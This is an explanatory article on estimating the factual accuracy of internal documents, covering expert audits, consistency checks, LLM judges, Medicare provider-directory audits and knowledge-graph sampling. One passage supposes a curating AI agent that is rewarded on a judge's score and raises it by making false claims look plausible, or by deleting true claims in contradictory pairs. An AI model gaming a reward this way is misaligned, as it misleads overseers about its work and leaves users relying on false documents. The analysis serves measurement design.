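# Measuring the factual accuracy of a company's internal documents, and what happens when an AI agent is rewarded on the measure

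## What makes an internal document correct, and three ways to measure it

A company's internal documents are the policies, procedures, product pages, project notes and similar texts that its staff and, increasingly, its software rely on. Their factual accuracy is the share of statements in them that are true. Nobody can check every statement in a large collection, so companies and researchers estimate this share by having experts audit a sample, using software to find statements that contradict each other, or having a large language model (LLM, a system trained on text to produce and assess text) grade the documents. A company can also let an AI agent edit the documents and reward it when the estimate rises, but whether this makes the documents more accurate depends on what the estimate measures.

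*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case in British Columbia, concerned a wrong statement by an airline's chatbot. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and that day he used Air Canada's website to look for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision, the chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to an Air Canada webpage which said that nobody could apply after completing the trip. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied on 17 November. In February 2023, after an exchange of emails, an Air Canada representative conceded that the chatbot's answer contained "misleading words". The tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages. It held Air Canada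 responsible for everything on its website, whether from a static page or a chatbot, and noted that the airline had not explained why the page deserved more trust than the chatbot.

The airline's practice showed which text was right, which could not be determined by comparing the two. Air Canada's employees told Moffatt that the airline did not allow retroactive applications, so the page was correct and the chatbot was wrong. The cause of the chatbot's error is still unknown. In TechRadar's *What is Version Drift in AI?*, the founder of a document-management company blames outdated policy information, but the tribunal made no such finding, and Air Canada did not explain to the tribunal how the chatbot worked.

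### Claims, ground truth and support

A claim is a single statement in a document that someone can check as true or false on its own. This invented sentence from a staff handbook contains two: "Staff may carry ten days of unused leave into the next year and must take them by 31 March." The number of days and the deadline are separate claims, and either can be false while the other is true. Splitting text into claims can add claims or miss some, a limitation listed in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), a paper on training language models to write more factual text.

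Accuracy is the share of claims in a collection that are true now, in the world or in the company's actual practice. To judge a claim, a checker compares it with the ground truth, a fact established independently of the document that makes the claim. In the ten-day example, the ground truth is the rule the payroll office actually applies. A claim has support if it agrees with a given source. Support is weaker than accuracy because the source may itself be wrong or out of date.

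Before counting anything, an auditor has to set a rule for cases like the following. If the company cut the allowance to five days in January and the checker has only last year's handbook, the claim of ten days is fully supported but false. If the handbook has always listed five days, but the head of personnel agreed to ten at a meeting and payroll applies ten, a team page that lists ten is true even though the handbook contradicts it and no other document supports it. If the Dublin office allows ten days and the Toronto office allows five, the claim is right for readers in Dublin but misleads those in Toronto. It is false as a statement about all staff, and adding the words "in Dublin" would correct it.

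Some researchers already judge the two properties separately. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) tests how faithfully language models describe places from a supplied brief. It checks whether each claim could have come from the brief and, separately, whether the claim is correct. In the paper's worked example, one claim gets the number of restaurants wrong, although the brief records 79, and another correctly names the neighbourhood, which the brief omits. A test of support alone would reject both. But the scheme treats the brief as correct, so a claim that repeats an error in the brief would pass. The old handbook is an example of this problem, which is probably common in companies.

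Procedures are also hard to check, because "true" can mean either that the company prescribes a step or that staff carry it out. McMillan (2026), in *Using Functional Resonance Analysis Methodology to identify potential safety improvements*, compared a British veterinary hospital's written procedures for giving drugs by infusion with the accounts of 45 staff. The written process had seven steps. McMillan's model of the actual process had 43 interlocking functions (45 in the paper's abstract), and staff under pressure shortened or skipped double-checks and sometimes used older versions of the dose calculator. McMillan concluded that the procedures were incomplete, not wrong. *Protocols versus practice* found similar departures from procedure among community pharmacists in England, though in a simulation. A sentence such as "a second person checks every dose" can state the rule correctly even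 when staff skip the check, so the auditor must know whether the document is meant to describe the rule or the practice.

### Why internal facts are hard to check

A claim about a company's refund limit can be harder to check than a date in an encyclopaedia, which readers can look up in other books. The claim may have no second source, or only sources copied from the first. Outsiders often cannot see the documents at all. For *The management of patients who self-harm in adult inpatient mental health settings*, Sharp, Johnson and colleagues (2025) had to file freedom-of-information requests for the policies of English mental health trusts (the public bodies that run these services) because not all trusts publish them. Three trusts still withheld every relevant policy on grounds of patient safety.

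Confidentiality also explains why researchers invent companies to study. In *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026) generated about 500,000 emails, chat messages, tickets and wiki pages for a fictional technology firm, to test systems that answer questions from company files. They added misfiled documents and near-duplicates with altered facts, and used codenames and acronyms that mean nothing outside the firm. Although they invented the company, they could not be sure that every reference answer was correct, because an unrelated document may happen to supersede the intended answer and nobody could read them all. They therefore call their reference answers "revisable hypotheses". Answers about a real company are presumably even harder to verify, because its documents were not written from a plan.

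Some documents' owners have left. In *Learning From Software Failures* (2025), a case study at a national space research centre, six of ten participants described losing knowledge of past failures as developers came and went. *CHOIR* (2025) reports on interviews with 11 professors about their research labs. Seven had shared documents for students, but most of these were not comprehensive or up to date, and the senior students who could fill the gaps would graduate. Both samples are small and come from research organisations, so they show how knowledge can be lost but not how often this happens in companies.

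Correcting a document does not correct its copies. The document-management founder argues in TechRadar that each "Save As" or email attachment creates a version that nobody will update again. The head of another software firm, in TechRadar's *The accountability gap behind one of AI's biggest risks*, describes policies that are corrected in one system but stay wrong in three others. Both men sell products for this problem, and neither offers a count. *Do guidelines influence the implementation of health programs?*, a study of Uganda's health guidelines, found that 23% of some documents lacked a publication date, and that districts held versions of the same HIV guideline from 2001, 2003 and 2006 with no indication of whether the newer replaced the older. An old record is not necessarily an error. In *MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026), another test built on simulated workplaces, earlier records stay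 unchanged after a correction, as they do in companies, and a system has to work out which value applied at the time in question.

The review date printed on a policy is the easiest sign of staleness to check. Sharp and colleagues found that 10 of 56 policies (18%) were past their review date and another four had none. Cousins, Richards and colleagues (2022), in *Healthcare organization policy recommendations for the governance of surgical innovation*, found that 50 of 113 hospital policies were overdue for review when they received them. These figures measure upkeep rather than accuracy, since an overdue policy may still be entirely correct and a recently re-signed one may be false.

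### Three methods

In an expert audit, people who know the field or process well enough to judge whether a claim is true take a random sample of claims, find the ground truth for each, and count how many are correct. Stratified sampling usually works best. The experts divide the collection into groups, or strata, sample each one, and weight the results by group size. The estimate comes with a margin of error, which is half the width of the interval around it, at 95% confidence unless stated otherwise. A few hundred checks can make that margin acceptably small, but they can take a lot of expert time. McMillan's analysis of one hospital process took about 40 hours. An audit also doesn't detect false claims outside the sample, and experts can start checking whether a source supports a claim, instead of whether the claim is true, without noticing. Sharp and colleagues did this knowingly. They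 marked policies against 20 standards from national guidelines published in 2004 and 2011, although newer guidelines had come out three months before they began collecting data. This was fair to hospitals that hadn't had time to adapt, but it measured agreement with a superseded source.

A consistency check looks for claims in the same collection that cannot all be true. It needs no ground truth to start, and it would have caught the contradiction between Air Canada's chatbot and its webpage, as well as arithmetic errors in the tribunal's decision. The decision lists Moffatt's two fares as $794.98 and $845.38, which add up to $1,640.36, but gives the total as $1,630.36. A second $10 error overstates what Moffatt should have paid, so correct sums would have raised the damages by $20. In this case, a reader can use the itemised taxes to tell which figures are wrong. In most company documents,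 a contradiction shows only that something is wrong, and someone has to ask which claim is correct. The check misses a false claim that appears only once or is repeated in every copy.

Software that compares texts by similarity of meaning cannot tell a contradiction from a harmless restatement. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) gives the example of "the service runs on port 8000" and "the service runs on port 8080", the second recorded after a migration. In the paper's measurements, contradictions were on average more similar to the original statement than paraphrases were, because changing one number is a smaller edit than rewording. The paper proposes comparing the structure of entries instead. When two entries have the same subject and relation but different values, the newer one replaces the older. This rule gives the wrong result if the newer value is a typing error.

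The LLM judge is a large language model that grades text, here for correctness, and judged accuracy is the share of claims it accepts. It can grade a whole collection at low cost, which a panel of experts cannot. But it cannot check a claim at its source, such as the payroll office. Unless someone supplies the ground truth, it compares the claim with the documents it receives and what it learned in training, so its verdict is closer to support than to truth. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of question-answering agents for companies, scores truth and support separately because an answer can contain the expected facts and still add claims that the evidence does not support. It takes experiments to find out how closely such judges agree with experts and which errors they miss.

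### What a judge's score implies about accuracy

Two numbers describe a checker's mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of true claims that it accepts, and specificity is the share of false claims that it rejects. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply both to LLM judges. The claims a judge accepts are the true ones it recognises plus the false ones it lets through, so on average

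judged accuracy = accuracy × sensitivity + (1 − accuracy) × (1 − specificity).

A judge that accepts everything has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero, and gives any collection a perfect score. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, the values in Lee and colleagues' own illustration, the score is too high when true accuracy is below 75% and too low when it is above. If both numbers are known, the equation can run backwards, a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect tests:

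accuracy = (judged accuracy + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

It requires that sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 100%. Both are estimated from a calibration set of claims that people and the judge have each graded. Lee and colleagues treat the human grade as ground truth and assume that any disagreement among the graders has been resolved. Those assumptions may not hold for a procedure whose author left two years ago.

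The example repository is an invented collection of 100,000 claims in three groups. The last column of the table shows the results from the judge just described.

| Group | Claims | True | False | Accuracy | Judged accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Policies | 10,000 | 9,800 | 200 | 98% | 88.8% |
| Products and procedures | 50,000 | 45,000 | 5,000 | 90% | 84.0% |
| Project notes | 40,000 | 28,000 | 12,000 | 70% | 72.0% |
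| All | 100,000 | 82,800 | 17,200 | 82.8% | 79.7% |

The overall figure weights each group by its size; a plain average of the three percentages would give 86%. Project notes hold about 70% of the false claims. But accuracy counts every claim equally, even though a customer could take the company to a tribunal over one of the 200 false policy claims. Using the judge also narrows the measured gap between policies and notes from 28 points to about 17.

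As long as sensitivity and specificity stay constant, the distortion does little harm to comparisons over time, although with this judge a ten-point gain in accuracy appears as a six-point gain. A curating agent, an AI agent that edits, merges, deletes and writes documents in a company's knowledge base, can break that condition because it rewrites the text that the judge grades. If its edits made false claims more plausible and specificity fell from 70% to 40%, judged accuracy in the example repository would rise from 79.7% to 84.8%, even though all 17,200 false claims remained. A reward based on that score would reinforce those edits as readily as real corrections. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without achieving what it was meant to measure. If the agent were instead rewarded for reducing contradictions, it would receive the same reward for deleting the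 true claim in a contradictory pair as for deleting the false one.

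## Health insurers' provider directories: checking records by calling the people listed

Medicare Advantage plans are private health insurance plans that Americans eligible for Medicare, mostly people over 65, can choose instead of the government's own coverage. Each plan's online provider directory lists the doctors in its network, with their specialties, addresses and phone numbers, and shows whether they accept new patients. A patient who relies on a wrong entry may fail to get an appointment or may receive an unexpected bill. An auditor can check most of these claims by phoning the doctor's office. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, checked samples totalling about 18,000 doctors this way between 2016 and 2018 and found that about half of their listed locations had an error.

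### How the calls worked

*Online Provider Directory Review*, by two CMS officials, Willard and Reinhard (2016), describes the first round. CMS chose 54 insurers, about a third of the total, and took one contract from each. From each contract's directory it picked 108 doctors, split about evenly between primary care, cardiology, oncology and ophthalmology. Callers checked every location listed for these 5,832 doctors, 11,646 locations in all.

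The callers introduced themselves as CMS staff, confirmed that the person on the phone could answer their questions, and checked each item in the entry: the doctor's name, practice name, specialty, address (including suite number), and phone number, and whether the doctor accepted the plan and was taking new patients. When an item was wrong, they asked for the correct information, so the audit produced corrections as well as a count of errors.

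CMS counted a location as wrong if patients could not book an appointment with the doctor there, whether because the doctor had retired, worked only at another office of the same group, or came in only to read X-rays. It did not count wrong practice names as errors, although 1,121 of the 8,540 entries that listed a practice name (13%) had the wrong one.

The callers checked only what the directory contained, so they could not find doctors who were missing from it. Such omissions can be common. The Office of Inspector General (OIG), the watchdog of the US health department, examined maternity care in the directories of three large insurers' Medicaid plans, which cover people on low incomes. According to TechTarget's news report *OIG: Medicaid managed care provider directories have inaccuracies*, Centene's directories left out 35% of the providers in its network, UnitedHealthcare's 25% and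 Elevance's 11%. Omissions do not lower a directory's accuracy, and an insurer could even raise it by deleting every entry it was unsure of, including the correct ones.

### Counting doctors, locations or claims

In the first round, 5,257 locations (45.1%) had at least one error. At 3,606 of them, the doctor should not have been listed. Some of these doctors had retired or died years earlier, according to *CMS Provider Directory Review Results In 21 Warning Letters; Fines Could Follow* (Kelly, 2017). CMS also suspected that group practices were sending insurers one list for the whole group, which placed every doctor at every office.

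The error rate from the same calls depends on the unit counted. Of the doctors checked, 46.9% had an error at one or more of their locations. The average of the 54 insurers' location error rates was lower, at 41.4%, because insurers with many listed locations tended to have higher error rates and the average counts every insurer equally. CMS did not publish a rate by claim, but it would have been far lower. If each location entry contains six claims and each faulty entry has only one error, the error rate by claim is 7.5%.

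Larger units also look worse because they contain more that can be wrong. Willard and Reinhard reported that 30% of doctors with one listed location had an error, compared with 57% of those with two and 70% of those with three. They described the risk as growing exponentially with the number of locations, but most of this rise would occur even if every location had the same 30% chance of an error, independently of the others. In that case, 51% of doctors with two locations and 66% of those with three would have at least one error. Their figures also give a rising error rate per location, from 30% for doctors with one location to 37% for those with two, 43% for those with three and 69% for those with six. This fits the explanation that group practices list their doctors at all their locations.

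A company that audits its own documents can likewise measure accuracy by claim or by document. The policies in the example repository are 98% accurate by claim. If each policy document makes 20 claims and the errors fall at random, about a third of the documents contain at least one false claim. The rate by document is useful to a reader deciding whether to rely on a whole page. The rate by claim is better for comparing long documents with short ones, or the same documents before and after someone splits or merges them, because splitting a page changes the number of pages but not the claims.

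### Weighting errors by severity

CMS weighted errors by how likely they were to keep a patient from seeing the doctor. An error had a weight of 3 if the doctor was not at the location or did not treat patients in the listed specialty, or if the phone number was wrong. A wrong street address had a weight of 2. A wrong suite number or a mistake about whether the doctor accepted new patients had a weight of 1, and a mistake in the doctor's name had a weight of 0. Each location received the weight of its worst error, so an entry with a wrong phone number, street and suite scored the same as one with only a wrong phone number. This scoring is reasonable for measuring harm to patients, who can't get through in either case, but it understates the work of correcting the directory.

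Willard and Reinhard included a sample report for an invented insurer with 297 locations. Of these, 106 had an error of weight 3, three had one of weight 2 and 20 had one of weight 1. The plain error rate is 43.4%. One way to calculate a weighted rate is to divide the sum of the weights by what it would be if every location had an error of weight 3, which gives 344 out of 891, or 38.6%. The two rates are close because most of the errors were serious, as they were in the real directories.

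CMS set the weights by judgement and later revised them. In Willard and Reinhard's slides of October 2016, an entry that wrongly showed a doctor as open to new patients had the lowest weight. LaPointe reports in *Provider Directory Accuracy Issues Persist for Medicare Advantage* that by the third round it was among the most heavily weighted errors. CMS may have made the change earlier. In the slides, 35.5% of all locations in the first round had errors of the highest priority, but according to Kelly, the final report gave 38.4% for the most serious errors. Moving the 314 locations with this one error into the top group would give 38.2%, which accounts for nearly all of the difference. A company that changes its weights between audits should recalculate the older results, or it may mistake the effect of the new weights for a change in the documents.

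A scale from 1 to 3 may also be too narrow. Suppose the company in the example assigns a weight of 3 to each false policy claim, 2 to each false product or procedure claim, and 1 to each false project note. The 200 false policy claims then make up less than 3% of the weighted total, so correcting all of them would barely change the score. If one wrong refund policy can do more damage than a hundred outdated notes, the company needs a much larger weight for policy claims or a separate figure for them.

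### When the insurer disagrees

CMS sent each insurer its initial findings. The insurer could accept them or contest them with documents, and CMS then made the final decision. The published rates count only the errors that remained after this step. The insurer had 30 days to correct its directory, and CMS made further calls to confirm the corrections.

Some disputes were about which fact mattered. Willard and Reinhard noted that many doctors did not know they had a contract with the insurer. The insurer could then produce a signed contract for a doctor whose receptionist was turning its members away. The contract shows that the doctor is in the network, but the call shows that a patient would struggle to see that doctor. This is the same problem as the handbook that lists five days of leave when payroll applies ten. An auditor should decide which fact counts before the first call, because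 otherwise whoever loses the argument will want to reopen it for each entry.

The calls also rarely showed who was responsible for an out-of-date entry. Callers asked whether anyone had told the insurer about the change, but got a yes or no for only 165 of 3,030 records, about 5%. An auditor could establish that a doctor had left, but usually not whether the practice had failed to report it or the insurer had failed to act on the report.

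Offices that callers can't reach also make accuracy harder to measure. Counting their entries as errors can mark accurate ones as wrong, and leaving them out can hide practices that have closed. It's safer to publish the lowest and highest possible accuracy. If 50 entries in 100 are correct, 40 are wrong and 10 offices never answer, accuracy in that sample is between 50% and 60%.

*Directories on the Hook* (2026), National Law Review's account of the current rules, describes CMS memoranda from 2020 and 2022 that later excused some errors. Under them, a wrong entry is not a compliance error if it matches the government's own register of providers and the insurer contacts the doctor within 30 days. This seems fair to an insurer that relied on an official source, but the entry is still false, and a patient who drives to the address will not find the doctor. An insurer's compliance record therefore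 partly measures whether entries have a source to support them, rather than whether they are true. The same is true of a company's own audits if they excuse a false record because it matches an official system.

### Comparing directories with each other

Comparing what different insurers list for the same doctor is another way to look for errors, and it takes less work than calling. *Inconsistencies found in 81% of Provider Directories Across Large Health Insurers* (Asser, 2023) describes one such comparison, which Neel Butala, a physician at the University of Colorado, and colleagues published in the medical journal *JAMA* in March 2023. In September 2022, they searched the directories of UnitedHealth, Elevance, Cigna, Aetna and Humana for physicians enrolled in Medicare, matching them by name and zip code. Of nearly 635,000 physicians, about 450,000 appeared in at least two directories,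 and 81% of those had inconsistent entries. Some of the researchers worked for HiLabs, which sells software for improving health plans' data and so benefits from attention to the problem.

The comparison covered about 77 times as many doctors as the first round of calls. But the 81% figure measures disagreement between directories, and entries can differ without being wrong, as when two insurers list different offices for a doctor who works at both. The rate also rises with the number of directories compared, because two entries form only one pair that can disagree, while five form ten. According to MedCity News, addresses and specialties agreed for 28.6% of physicians in two directories and for only 7.8% of those in five.

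Agreement doesn't prove that an entry is right, either. A group practice that reports every doctor at every office may send the same list to all five insurers. If they all copy it, the five directories agree on an address where a doctor has never worked. A call to that office would expose the error, but the comparison would count the doctor as consistent. In CMS's first round, doctors listed at the wrong location made up more than two thirds of the faulty entries, so the comparison is weakest at detecting an especially common kind of error. It also can't show which of two conflicting addresses is correct.

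A follow-up paper, *Characterizing physician directory data quality* (2024), also compared each insurer's entries with the federal file of physicians enrolled in Medicare. Depending on the insurer, addresses matched for 41% to 50% of physicians, phone numbers for 14% to 32%, and specialties for 80% to 87%. The federal file is official, but it can also be out of date, and a doctor can bill from one address and see patients at another. The comparison therefore still measures support, meaning whether another record agrees with an entry, rather than whether the entry is correct. Comparisons like this are useful for finding entries to check by phone. For example, if two insurers list different specialties for the same doctor, an auditor can call and ask which is right. Choosing calls this way is an efficient way to correct errors, but it can't give the overall error rate, which needs a random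 sample.

### Whether repeated audits improved accuracy

CMS completed three rounds of calls by 2018 and a further review in 2024. The figures for the three rounds come from CMS's *Online Provider Directory Review Report Final* (2017), *Online Provider Directory Review Report Round Two* (2018) and *Online Provider Directory Review Report* (2018). The figures for the 2024 review come from National Law Review.

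| Period of review | Insurers | Locations | Locations with an error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| February–August 2016 | 54 | 11,646 | 45.1% |
| September 2016–August 2017 | 64 | 14,869 | 52.2% |
| November 2017–July 2018 | 52 | 10,504 | 48.7% |
| June 2022–June 2024 | 142 | 18,852 | 44.3% |

After eight years the error rate was about the same as at the start. This is weak evidence about the audits' effect, though, because nobody knows what the rate would have been without them. CMS also reviewed mostly different insurers in each of the first three rounds and changed its procedure along the way. *Nearly half of Medicare Advantage physician directories have errors*, from Becker's, reports that CMS warned that the results of those rounds were not comparable.

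A better test would follow the insurers that CMS checked twice. According to The Healthcare Guys, a health-technology blog, the second round covered nine insurers from the first round and 55 new ones. Quest Analytics, in *2017 CMS Medicare Advantage Provider Directory Audits Are Out*, gave an error rate of 52.6% across 12,780 locations for 55 insurers. If those were the 55 new ones, subtracting them from the full round leaves about 2,090 locations for the other nine, with an error rate of about 50%. This estimate is inferred from rounded figures, and without the nine insurers' earlier rates it can't show whether they improved, but it does suggest that a first audit had not fixed their directories.

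This has three plausible explanations. An insurer that corrected everything CMS found would have fixed the entries of 108 doctors and left the rest of its directory unchanged. CMS blamed insurers for trusting information from outside vendors and the doctors themselves without testing it. The penalties were also mild. In the first round, 52 of the 54 insurers received a notice or warning letter, and after the third round CMS had still not fined anyone, according to the Medicare Rights Center's *Medicare Advantage Directories Remain Full of Errors Due to CMS Inaction*.

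More recent findings from outside CMS are no better. In October 2025 the OIG reported on mental health and addiction care, again according to National Law Review. On average, 55% of the providers listed in the networks it studied had not treated a single enrollee in 2023. Some of these listings may still be correct, because a doctor with no patients from a plan may be willing to see them. But the OIG also surveyed inactive providers and found that 72% of those surveyed should not have been listed. Treatment records gave the OIG an easy way to find entries that might be wrong, and the survey established which of them were errors. The OIG recommended that CMS use such data to monitor networks and continue exploring a single national directory.

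### How quickly a result ages

Doctors move, retire and close their lists to new patients, so an audit result describes a directory only at the time of the calls. When CMS published its first report in January 2017, the results were about five to eleven months old. By then the second round of calls had been under way for four months, so insurers had little time to learn from the first.

The REAL Health Providers Act, part of a spending law signed in February 2026, requires more frequent checks of Medicare Advantage directories from 2028. CMS proposed the details in October 2026. Insurers would have to verify their entries at least every 90 days, instead of yearly as now, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMS Proposal Would Require Extensive Provider Directory Changes In MA* (2026). They would also have to charge in-network prices to patients who relied on a wrong entry.

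Suppose that 20% of a directory's entries go out of date over a year, at an even pace, and that each verification corrects all of them. With yearly verification, the stale share climbs from zero to 20% and averages 10%. With quarterly verification, it climbs to 5% and averages 2.5%. Under the yearly schedule, an auditor would find no stale entries the day after a verification, but would find 20% of entries out of date the day before the next one. A company that wants a fair estimate should therefore check at random times. It should also re-check prices or contact details sooner than the history of a finished project.

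CMS has also begun to check directories with software. Insurers now send it their directory data for the website where patients compare plans. In a memo to insurers, CMS (2026) warned that its automated checks might produce new findings as they matured, even where the data had not changed, so a rise in findings may mean only that the software has improved. The most serious findings concern structural failures in the submitted file, but a file without such failures can still list a doctor who has died.

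From 2029, each insurer's directory will have a public accuracy score. According to Quest Analytics, insurers must calculate the score themselves, by a method the government specifies, from a random sample of the providers listed plus an extra sample from specialties with above-average error rates. The law also requires the method to account for how important each item is, so severity weights will affect the published score. An insurer could lose customers because of a low score, so it will have a reason to correct its directory, but also a reason to count doubtful entries as correct when it grades its own sample.

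## Knowledge graphs: estimating accuracy from a few hundred expert checks

A knowledge graph is a database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Michael Jordan – graduated from – UNC". Search engines, digital assistants and recommendation systems rely on graphs with millions or billions of facts, far more than people could check. These graphs are easier to audit than a company's documents in one way, because each fact is already a separate claim and nobody has to split text into claims first.

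In *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation*, Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello (2026) simulated audits of six knowledge graphs (KGs) for which they already had the right label for every fact. Estimating a graph's accuracy to within 5 points took between about 50 and 400 checks, depending on the graph and the method. They also tried using LLMs to grade the facts in place of experts, and using them only to sort the facts into groups from which experts drew their samples. The LLMs' accuracy estimates were often far off, but the sorting reduced the number of expert checks.

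### Checking in batches until the margin is small enough

In each round, the auditor draws a small batch of facts at random, and experts label each one correct or incorrect. The auditor then uses all the labels collected so far to estimate the accuracy and its margin of error. The rounds continue until the margin of error is 5 points or less, which avoids paying for more checks than the target requires.

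For a simple random sample, the estimate is the share of checked claims that are correct. If that share is p and the experts have checked n claims, the usual formula for the margin at 95% confidence is

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n).

In the example repository, where 82.8% of the claims are true, 400 checks give a margin of error of about ±3.7 points. A margin of ±5 points takes about 219 checks.

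The formula does not include the size of the collection. Size matters only when the sample is a large part of the collection, and then the margin is smaller than the formula gives. Marchesin and Silvello tested this in *Binomial Confidence Intervals for Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation* on an artificial graph of just over 100 million facts. At 90% accuracy, an audit took 131 checks on average, only slightly more than for a graph of 1,860 facts about sport. At 50% accuracy, it took 380, because p × (1 − p) is largest at 50%.

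The formula fails when nearly every fact is correct. If a sample contains no errors, p is 100% and the margin is zero, even though the auditor hasn't checked the entire collection. Marchesin and Silvello ran 1,000 simulated audits on 1,386 facts from YAGO, a graph of general knowledge, of which 99% were correct. They required at least 30 checks, and the average audit stopped after 33. The interval contained the true accuracy in only 20% of the runs, instead of the intended 95%, because a sample of 30 facts from such a graph contains no errors about three times in four, and the auditor then stops and reports 100% with a margin of zero.

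They fixed this by using the Wilson interval, which shifts its centre towards 50% and never has zero width. When all n checks find correct claims, its lower end is n / (n + 3.84). With this interval, the YAGO audits needed 40 checks on average, and the interval contained the true accuracy in 99% of runs.

More recent audits use credible intervals. A 95% credible interval is a range that contains the true accuracy with 95% probability, given the sample and a starting assumption. A confidence interval, as *Credible Intervals for Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation* (2025) explains, describes how reliable a procedure is over many repeated samples. If the auditor starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely and finds c correct claims in n checks, the probabilities of the possible accuracies follow a Beta(c + 1, n − c + 1) distribution. The credible interval is the shortest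 range that holds 95% of that distribution. Marchesin and colleagues calculate the interval under three starting assumptions and keep the shortest. This reduces the number of checks needed, but it makes a small sample without errors look more reassuring than it would if the auditor only used the assumption that every accuracy is equally likely.

### Why it is cheaper to check several facts about one entity

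An expert who checks a fact about Michael Jordan must first work out whether it concerns the basketball player or the computer scientist of the same name. The second fact about the same man doesn't need that step, and the source that settled the first fact may settle the second as well. Gao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Knowledge Graph Accuracy Evaluation*, timed one annotator on a graph of films. Fifty facts about 50 different subjects took much longer than 50 facts about 11 subjects. They proposed a simple cost model:

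cost = number of entities × c₁ + number of facts × c₂.

Marchesin and colleagues set c₁, the time to identify an entity, at 0.0125 hours (45 seconds), and c₂, the time to verify a fact, at 0.0069 hours (25 seconds). Checking 50 facts about 50 entities would then take 58 minutes, compared with 29 minutes if the 50 facts were about 11 entities.

Timings from an actual audit also suggest that grouping checks by term saves time. *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality* (Martinelli, Marchesin and Silvello, 2026) reports on experts who checked whether software had linked terms in medical abstracts to the right entries in standard vocabularies. A check took about 13 seconds when the term was the same as in the previous check and about 25 seconds when it changed. The experts needed 13 hours and 17 minutes for 2,749 checks grouped by term, 29% less than the estimated 18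 hours and 44 minutes for the same checks in random order.

Grouping made each check faster, but it did not reduce the number of checks. At the measured accuracy of 91.5%, a simple random sample of about 120 links would already give a margin of error of 5 percentage points, so this audit's size is not a guide for other audits.

Two-stage cluster sampling takes advantage of the cheaper second fact. A cluster is the set of all facts about one entity. The auditor first draws entities at random, with a probability proportional to the number of facts about each, and then draws a few facts at random from each chosen entity. Marchesin and colleagues drew up to three. If the auditor draws k entities, and a₁ to aₖ are the shares of correct facts among those checked for each, then

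estimated accuracy = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₖ) / k.

A plain average of the results is right because larger entities are already more likely to be drawn. An entity with Mᵢ of the graph's M facts is drawn with probability Mᵢ / M. If its true accuracy is μᵢ, the expected result of each draw is the sum of (Mᵢ / M) × μᵢ over all entities, which is the accuracy of the whole graph. Weighting the results by size again would give large entities too much weight.

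The drawback is that errors often occur together. If a page is five years old and one of its claims is out of date, the others probably are too, so checking them adds less information than checking claims elsewhere. With m claims from each page and a correlation of r between the correctness of two claims on the same page, the number of checks needed is multiplied by about 1 + (m − 1) × r.

Suppose an auditor of the example repository checks five claims per page, spending 45 seconds on each page and 25 seconds on each claim. Without clustering, the audit needs 219 checks and takes 4.3 hours. If r, the correlation between claims on the same page, is 0.1, clustering raises the number of checks to about 307 but cuts the time to 2.9 hours. If r is 0.5, clustering raises the number of checks to 657 and the time to 6.2 hours. The two methods take the same time when r is about 0.26.

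Marchesin and Silvello found that clustering cut the time for an audit at 90% accuracy from 2.56 hours to 1.16 on their artificial graph. But they had assigned errors to facts independently, so the graph had no groups of related errors to slow the audit down. On the real sports graph, the time fell less, from 2.13 hours to 1.60.

### Dividing the collection into strata

Stratified sampling reduces the number of checks in a different way. With three groups, the formula for the estimate is

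estimated accuracy = W₁ × p₁ + W₂ × p₂ + W₃ × p₃,

where W is a group's share of all claims and p is the share of correct claims in that group's sample. The margin depends on the variation inside each group:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(sum of W² × p × (1 − p) / n over the groups),

where n is now the number of checks in the group. With proportional allocation, each group receives checks in proportion to its size. In the example repository, 400 checks then split into 40 policies, 200 products and procedures, and 160 project notes.

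Optimal allocation gives more checks to groups that are large or mixed. Each group's number of checks is proportional to W × √(p × (1 − p)). The auditor doesn't know p in advance, but can estimate it from a small pilot sample. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) used pilots this way in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* to estimate how much abusive content social media platforms fail to remove. They added one imaginary violation and one imaginary harmless post to each pilot, so that a group with no violations in its pilot would still receive some checks.

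| Design, 400 checks | Policies | Products and procedures | Project notes | Overall margin |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Simple random | about 40 | about 200 | about 160 | ±3.7 points |
| Proportional strata | 40 | 200 | 160 | ±3.5 points |
| Optimal allocation | 16 | 173 | 211 | ±3.4 points |
| Equal numbers | 133 | 133 | 133 | ±4.0 points |

Strata save few checks because the three groups' average accuracies don't differ enough. The total variance among the claims, p × (1 − p), is 0.142. Proportional strata remove only the part that comes from differences between the groups' averages, which is 0.011, or 8%. The rest is variance within the groups. For instance, 70% of the claims in project notes are true, but knowing that a claim comes from a project note doesn't help to tell whether it is one of them. For a margin of ±5 points, proportional strata reduce the number of checks only from 219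 to about 202.

Stratified sampling saves checks when the auditor can separate mostly true claims from mostly false ones. If half of a collection were 99% accurate and the other half 40%, sampling each half in proportion to its size would save 41% of the checks. Stratifying by document type is still worthwhile when the company already records the type, because it takes no extra work and guarantees that every type appears in the sample.

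### When to check more of a small group

An audit with an overall margin of ±3.5 points can still give a very imprecise estimate for policies. If the true policy error rate is 2%, there is a 45% chance that 40 checks will find no errors, and the company might conclude that its policies are flawless. But under the equal-chances assumption, the 95% credible interval for 40 clean checks extends to an error rate of about 7%, or 700 false policy claims rather than the actual 200. The Wilson interval extends to almost 9%. Optimal allocation makes this worse because it assigns only 16 checks to policies, and the credible interval for 16 clean checks extends to about 16%.

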